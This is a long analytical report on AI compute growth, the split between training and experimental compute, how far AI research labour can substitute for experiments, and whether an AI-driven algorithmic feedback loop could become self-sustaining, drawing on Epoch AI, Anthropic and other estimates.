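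Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as in the November estimate, they reach 80% in a little over three years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

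Speeding up the supply would be extremely expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the companies with the largest cloud data centres are already set to spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year. Bogaart and colleagues report that first-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter and very close to Epoch AI's February forecast. They project more than $1 trillion for 2027.

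For the chip stock to keep growing fourfold a year while chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of present world output. Epoch AI concludes that such spending would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

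Chips are already scarce. The hourly price of renting one has risen about 30% this year. Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold.

The companies' plans suggest that growth will slow but not stop suddenly. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold. Its computing power would grow faster, perhaps 3.3-fold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

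The 2025 argument therefore seems to have put the slowdown too early for the leading companies, but it may still be right about the industry. The leading companies' total compute will probably start growing more slowly some time between 2027 and 2029, which fits the slowdown from about 2028 in OpenAI's spending forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, however, projects that current trends will continue through 2030.

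The stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. If the stock triples in one year and spending then stops rising, the stock would grow about 2-fold in the next year, 1.7-fold in the one after and 1.6-fold in the third. Its growth would gradually approach 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves.

### Where research compute goes

Final training runs use only a small part of research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 to the final runs of released models. The other 90% paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. Experimental compute (E) therefore makes up most, but not necessarily all, of that 90%.

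The estimate combines reported spending with guesses about individual models. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $400 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, about a quarter of the R&D total. The finding that final runs account for a minority of spending is therefore fairly secure, though their exact share is uncertain.

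Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. A company catching up might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked elsewhere, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Much of MiniMax's training compute went into a video model, and without that model its share falls to about 12%.

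All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of operations, because they keep chips busier than experiments do, which involve failed jobs and waiting between tests. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as experiments, 10% of the spending would buy about 18% of the operations.

Developers spend so much on experiments because they want to be sure the algorithms are right before committing to a long and expensive run, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok 4 shows the risk of relying on size. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

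GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D spending had nearly doubled. A forecaster who looked only at final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

### Anthropic's account of Claude

Anthropic has since described a similar pattern. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who in November 2026 published a chart of how well OpenAI's models predict text before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits on progress, and Kaplan, in response, published Anthropic's own chart.

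Most of these models therefore used less than a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, which came out in 2025. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. But Kaplan says that some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier.

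A run of that size needs only a small part of Anthropic's chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. If all worked on one run at 30% of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. No company could use its chips that way, because they are spread over many sites and many serve customers. Still, the calculation suggests that Anthropic kept most of its runs small by choice, not because it lacked chips.

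Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers use compute to find better algorithms. Anthropic's compute spending grew about 90-fold between 2023 and late 2026, and much of that spending could have paid for the experiments behind its efficiency gains. So we can't tell from Kaplan's account whether algorithms would have improved as fast with fewer chips, or how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to contribute more to algorithm research and thinks this may speed up progress, even if training runs grow little.

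Kaplan's account weakens forecasts based on the size of training runs. Kaplan also says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which adds to the doubt about whether the fivefold trend still holds.

### What each kind of slowdown would affect

Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute (C), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K) as separate possible bottlenecks. A slowdown in C alone would reduce only the direct gain from larger training runs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has risen 3.5-fold a year. If it kept rising at that rate after C stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year, or somewhat less if many new methods depend on large training runs.

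C is also the easiest of the three to protect in a shortage. A developer that spends a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs can double C by cutting everything else by 11%. Epoch AI expected that such shifts could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two after total compute slowed. The size of new training runs is therefore a poor early warning of a shortage.

E is much harder to protect because it takes up most of the R&D budget. Cutting it would slow the search for better algorithms, though developers could still apply the ones they already had. The largest reserve is the compute that serves customers. OpenAI could roughly double its R&D compute by moving all of that reserve to research, but it could do this only once and would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

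Slower growth in K would limit how many AI researchers a company can run, but so far K appears to be a small part of research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. If K's share is about that size, K could grow roughly eightfold before it filled the whole R&D budget, even with no new chips. Its growth would have to stop well before that, because AI researchers also need compute for experiments.

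K can also do more work without more operations. According to Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Even so, the recent growth in agent use can't last long on existing chips. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling about every month. At that pace, a 12% share of the R&D budget would grow to the entire budget in about three months.

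## Whether research can advance without more compute

In a compute slowdown, a company could have far more AI researchers than it has chips to test their ideas on. The main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that the extra researchers would add nothing. Models of an intelligence explosion often assume that they would still add to progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves out experimental compute, though it acknowledges that a shortage could hold back progress. The two views differ mainly on how well labour can make up for missing experiments.

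### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company that minimises its costs to use 2% more compute per worker. A standard formula with equal weights for experimental compute (E) and research labour (L) is:

research effort = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. When the elasticity is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the square root of E × L.

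Suppose compute (E) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour then rises to 10 while compute stays the same. If the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 2, effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or 4.3. With an elasticity of 1, it rises to the square root of 10, or 3.2. If they replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. In this last case, adding more labour shrinks only the 0.05, so effort can never exceed 2.

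| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Duplicated work further reduces the effect of extra labour on progress. With λ at 0.6, ten times the labour makes algorithmic efficiency (A) improve 2.4 times as fast in the top row and 1.4 times as fast in the bottom row.

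The third row comes from Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which he calculates that unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. That ceiling would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after software was making a decade of progress every four months. For the next few years, how far the elasticity is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

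For a self-sustaining acceleration, though, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 1. Whitfill and Wu derived the conditions for such an acceleration when AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed. Above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition. At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. Below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

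The last result depends on what kind of experiment researchers need. If they can test ideas on models of a fixed ability, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs. Doubling A then doubles both the number of tests and the number of AI researchers, so neither limits the other, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β. But researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's newest one. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those tests, because it depends on how much compute the company has for research relative to its training runs.

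### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how much compute AI companies bought per researcher as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the relative price of compute halved, a company with an elasticity of 2.6 would buy six times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill would triple relative to its wage bill. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would buy only 1.4 times as much, and its compute bill would fall by about 30% relative to wages.

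The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Pay came from financial statements where they existed, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute was based on rental rates for the chips each company probably used.

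The first version of the model treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the newest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute became cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

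It isn't obvious which version is right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, taking account of the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on the least reliable number in the dataset. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of possible large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

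The first estimate isn't secure either. It falls to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results throughout, but this one reverses the conclusion about an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

A rougher test comes from the history of AI research, in which the ratio of compute to labour has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. In a comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson found this a convincing reason to expect an elasticity above 0.83 in the simple model. He thought it was weaker evidence if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less than raw compute.

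Many forecasters assume the middle case, in which fixed compute reduces the returns to research without capping effort. The size of the reduction depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Davidson and Houlden weight them equally, which halves the returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Giving compute that weight divides the returns by three, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and adds that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute.

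### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute could also limit algorithmic progress even if researchers needed no experiments. Some methods save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so their measured efficiency rises as training compute grows, even if no one invents anything new.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this effect in the history of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than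 half the compute. Together, including the change of network design, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew. Most didn't, but the exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. If the trend holds for larger models, the advantage would be about 77-fold for training runs the size of those in 2017 and about 350-fold for those in 2023.

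| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Other innovations included | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over those years might be only 20-fold.

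The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so progress against that baseline is zero. If much of the historical trend comes from gains that grow with scale, a slowdown in training compute would slow the growth of A as well. The slowdown could also make new methods harder to recognise, since an excellent one might look mediocre in a small test. The opposite happens too. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

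The evidence for this is limited. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller than measured. However, Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, and their history ends before reasoning models appeared.

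Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that inventing new methods often takes little compute. Of 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. But this count gives every innovation equal weight. If one or two produce most of the gains, the innovations still possible under a compute limit might be the less important half. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods that work at any scale improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times, while the most important advances depended on compute.

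In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that they do, but expects the effect to be small because he thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. He gives the hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. If training compute grows fivefold a year, three months of growth would add only about 5% to the method's measured benefit. This argument works well for companies' internal figures, which are mostly secret and which Davidson asks them to publish. It doesn't apply to estimates that compare today's models with those of ten years ago.

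Progress over the past year is also evidence against a strong dependence on training compute, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier came from the fairly small training runs that Kaplan described. Scaling up old inventions can't explain much of that progress, although the rapid growth in compute for experiments might.

### How fast algorithms improve

Forecasters also disagree about how fast A has been growing. The main estimates give the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year:

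| Estimate | Yearly gain | Uncertainty | Mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Initial training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | Mostly initial training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2× to 50× | Mostly initial training |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training, including reinforcement learning |

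The last range is an 80% interval and the others are 95% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives only 2.1-fold a year, but it leaves out data and everything after 2023.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The lowest figure in the table excludes improvements made after initial training, and early reasoning models alone brought gains on some benchmarks equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into the later stages of training, so Epoch AI had to guess at their contribution.

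The estimate also depends on the method. Ho and colleagues got the sixfold figure by combining the capability scores behind the ECI with data on training compute, then estimating how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. A different statistical fit to the same kind of data gave 20-fold. A simpler method, which compares how much compute similarly capable models used, gave about tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

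Direct comparisons can be badly wrong when the models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. The difference probably arose because xAI used compute less efficiently than OpenAI. Statistical models can be wrong for a similar reason when they assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in the 2024 paper up to nine times too high.

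*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

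These differences affect how much fixed compute would matter. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's returns assumes that A triples each year. If A instead grew tenfold each year, with the same growth in staff and compute, returns would be about 2. Dividing by three to account for fixed experimental compute leaves about 0.7, still below the threshold of 1. With Davidson and Houlden's equal weights, a similar calculation would give a result close to 1. Determining whether returns would reach the threshold with fixed compute therefore requires a better estimate of compute's role, not just the speed of past progress.

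### Getting more from each experiment

So far, labour and compute have been separate inputs. But better researchers can choose better experiments and so learn more from the same compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental research taste, in *TasteVal*.

The test has eight problems in AI research, such as improving training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A sample task, not one of the eight, is to choose 500 million tokens for training the best possible small model from a pool of about five billion, mostly unfiltered web text in nine languages. The AI system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every system tested, writes and runs the code on a single H100. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

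Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and the same budgets, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt at each problem became the standard. If an AI system needs 20 hours of chip time to match a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

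Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

A higher multiplier works like extra experimental compute, so it helps even if labour is a poor substitute for compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour raised research effort only 1.8-fold in the earlier example. If the AI researchers also get 2.3 times as much from each hour of chip time, effort rises 3.7-fold and its ceiling rises from 2 to 4.6. A multiplier that kept doubling every three months would grow 16-fold a year, while OpenAI's R&D compute grew about threefold in 2025.

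But the models' final scores, measured against the experts' results, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no statistically significant acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress on a problem usually slows as an attempt goes on. Near the end, a slightly better score can take many hours of chip time. A company trying to go beyond the best existing methods cares about the final result as well as how soon it matches an expert's, so the three-month doubling probably overstates the benefit.

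The tasks also favour AI. Each runs on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Real projects rarely have such a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, which put the model at a disadvantage in this comparison. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

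Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 final AI submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything new by this standard either, so the tasks may not require it. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because if the biggest gains come from rare inventions like the Transformer, skill at adjusting and combining known methods may not replace them. The tasks also don't test the ability to choose which problems to work on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's own test, is "no".

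Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automated research might unfold. The model's estimated probability that improvements in taste alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that gains on one chip carry over to research at the largest companies and that the untested parts of taste improve as quickly as the tested ones.

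More thinking might also replace some experiments. In one test, Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while it waited for results, and it began to predict outcomes in advance and set rules for stopping failed runs. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently for 53% more money. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the effect is real, a company could use some of its inference compute (K) to make up for a shortage of E.

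### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers have tried giving AI agents more compute. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research problems typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the rest of their budget on retries, debugging and near-repeats. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects on eight H100s instead of weaker chips. OpenAI's Codex agent did no better because it was limited by its ability to design experiments, and the average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

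Those agents are older than the best ones in TasteVal, and newer models use long compute budgets better. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts in TasteVal improved after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The two earlier tests also show that compute helps little without skill, but they don't measure how much skill helps when compute is limited, which is what matters in a slowdown.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want experiments on how well methods carry over from small training runs to large ones, and on how much progress comes from better data. Only a few companies could run these tests at full scale, because each test would need enough compute for a frontier training run. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were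 still asking companies to run them, with both labour and compute assigned at random.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options, using AI agents in place of human researchers and asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey may not reveal much, because few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish between the possible elasticities of substitution. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46% if the elasticity is 2, by 41% if it is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5. A tenfold increase would make these differences much larger, and a company can multiply its AI agents tenfold far more easily than its staff.

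## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. How well AI labour can replace experiments affects only one of those links.

If the result is 0.5, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) eventually leads to a further gain of 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The gains shrink and add up to 2%. If the result is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating even with compute and human labour fixed. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their model because some people use it for any feedback and others only for AI that builds its successors without human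 help.

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

returns to research × effort response × capability response > 1

Returns to research are λ/β, as before. The effort response is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The capability response, estimated at 6.5, converts gains in A into ECI points, so a 1% rise in A adds 0.065 points, a doubling adds about 4.5 and a tenfold rise adds about 15.

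Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of about 1, so the effort response must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per ECI point, for the loop to sustain itself. At exactly that value, doubling A adds 4.5 ECI points, those points double research effort, and the doubled effort eventually doubles A again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed to get about 15% more research done with the newer model to reach this threshold.

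They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, which puts the loop's strength at about 0.6. On fixed compute, a loop that weak would fade out. But while compute and staff keep growing, it would still make the long-run growth rate of A more than double what it would be if AI researchers never improved.

### Where the numbers come from

Cunningham and colleagues estimated λ/β by dividing the growth rate of A by that of research effort. For A, they used the threefold yearly gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for initial training between 2012 and 2023. For effort, they averaged the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. Staff and experimental compute both roughly tripled each year, so effort grew as fast as A and their estimate of λ/β was 1.

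They left out growth in inference compute for research (K) because they had no figures for how much companies spend on it. This matters more now than it did in the years their data cover. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Including growth in K would raise the estimate of effort and lower the estimate of returns.

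The capability response of 6.5 is the slope of a line fitted to the ECI scores and training compute of many models. It measures what more compute does, so it applies to better algorithms only if an efficiency gain is worth as much as the same increase in compute. An appendix gives an extreme case where it isn't:

effective compute = min(A, C) × C

If training compute (C) is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles effective compute, but raising A from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the company has more compute, so the capability response falls to zero and the loop stops. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many methods for large training runs because the runs kept growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

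The 9% is the roughest of these numbers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, published in the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, uplift would have had to be roughly tenfold.

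The two parts of this calculation don't quite match, because the staff were describing work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the uplift for Anthropic's engineers is probably above 2, based on how much code they produce, though others at METR disagree.

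### How far the answer moves

Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very loose and as a first draft. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Effort response needed | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.6 |
| A grows sixfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 0.9 |
| A grows tenfold a year | 7% | 1.2 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 0.4 |
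| Uplift is 2, not 4 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 0.2 |

The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold depends heavily on the growth rate of A. If A grows at Epoch AI's tenfold rate rather than the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself.

The observed rise in ECI scores limits how far this argument can go, however. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. With a capability response of 6.5, threefold growth in A accounts for about 7 of those points. Tenfold growth accounts for 15, which is slightly more than the total and leaves nothing for larger training runs. The highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would account for 27. If A is growing that fast, each gain in A must add fewer ECI points, which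 would push the threshold back up. The effort response needed is therefore probably between 7% and 15%, unless research effort has been growing much faster than threefold.

The most important correction in the other direction, shown in the last row of the table, is that uplift applies only to labour. If labour makes up a third of research effort and the other inputs don't change, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per ECI point. The loop's strength is then 0.2, at the top of Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2.

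Nobody knows how much AI would have to raise employees' productivity to double a lab's rate of progress. Anthropic has estimated that the uplift would need to be around 40-fold, about ten times what it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about fivefold would be enough. A fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's, assuming each doubling of uplift multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor.

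### Whether the response is rising

The 9% is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on how much the next ECI point will add. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is likely rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Anthropic's surveys don't yet show such a rise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that coding uplift in those surveys rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Mythos Preview, about seven months later. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Opus 4.6 about 153, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which read both numbers off a chart. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the earlier trend of 15.5 points a year, it scored five to six points below Opus 4.6.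 In that case, uplift rose 3.2-fold over 13 or 14 points, again about 9% a point. The comparison is weak because the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

The AI Futures Project expects uplift minus 1 to grow roughly exponentially, so that an uplift of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then 9. One of its forecasters estimates that coding uplift is now 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. With the ECI rising 15 points a year, that pattern implies an effort response of between 5% and 6% at an uplift of 2, 8% at an uplift of 4, and never more than 11%, even if coding were the whole of research. The effort response would pass a threshold of 9% when uplift reached about 7, but would never reach a threshold of 15%, so whether this pattern leads to a self-sustaining acceleration again depends on how fast A has been growing. The group expects uplift to grow somewhat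 faster than this.

### What spending on AI researchers implies

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effort response from a company's spending, without relying on self-reported productivity. A company that minimises its costs spends more on the inputs that add more to research. If 10% of its research spending goes on running AI researchers, then 1% more AI labour should raise total research effort by 0.1%.

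The method also requires an estimate of how improving AI researchers compares with running more of them. Older estimates suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by K's share of research spending gives the effort response. For the effort response to reach 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers.

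In one week of July, AI-driven research used 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. If it took up the same share of Anthropic's whole research budget, the effort response would be 2–4% and the loop's strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, which again agrees with Naam. The true share would be lower, because the budget includes salaries.

If AI labour were the only research input, the same numbers would give a strength of 1 to 2, meaning that each doubling of A would bring one to two doublings of research labour. This is similar to the values that Chan and colleagues and Davidson and Houlden assumed for fully automated research. The sceptical and explosive estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the sceptical ones are for research in which AI is a small part of the cost, while the explosive ones are for research in which AI does all the work.

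The method has two weaknesses. The exchange rate comes from dividing the results of two separate studies, which used different tasks and older models. A company may also still be learning how much AI research is worth buying, and if so, its current spending understates what AI adds. The rapid growth in K suggests that such learning is still under way.

### Acceleration that is narrow or temporary

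Even a loop strength above 1 wouldn't guarantee that AI improves faster at everything. The loop depends only on the skills that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy, may gain less and less from better algorithms, for example because the data needed to learn them are scarce.

In a hypothetical case, each doubling of A raises A's own growth rate by 15% but adds 20% less to broad capability than the previous doubling did. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate of broad capability by 1.15 × 0.8, or 0.92, so broad capability grows more and more slowly even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

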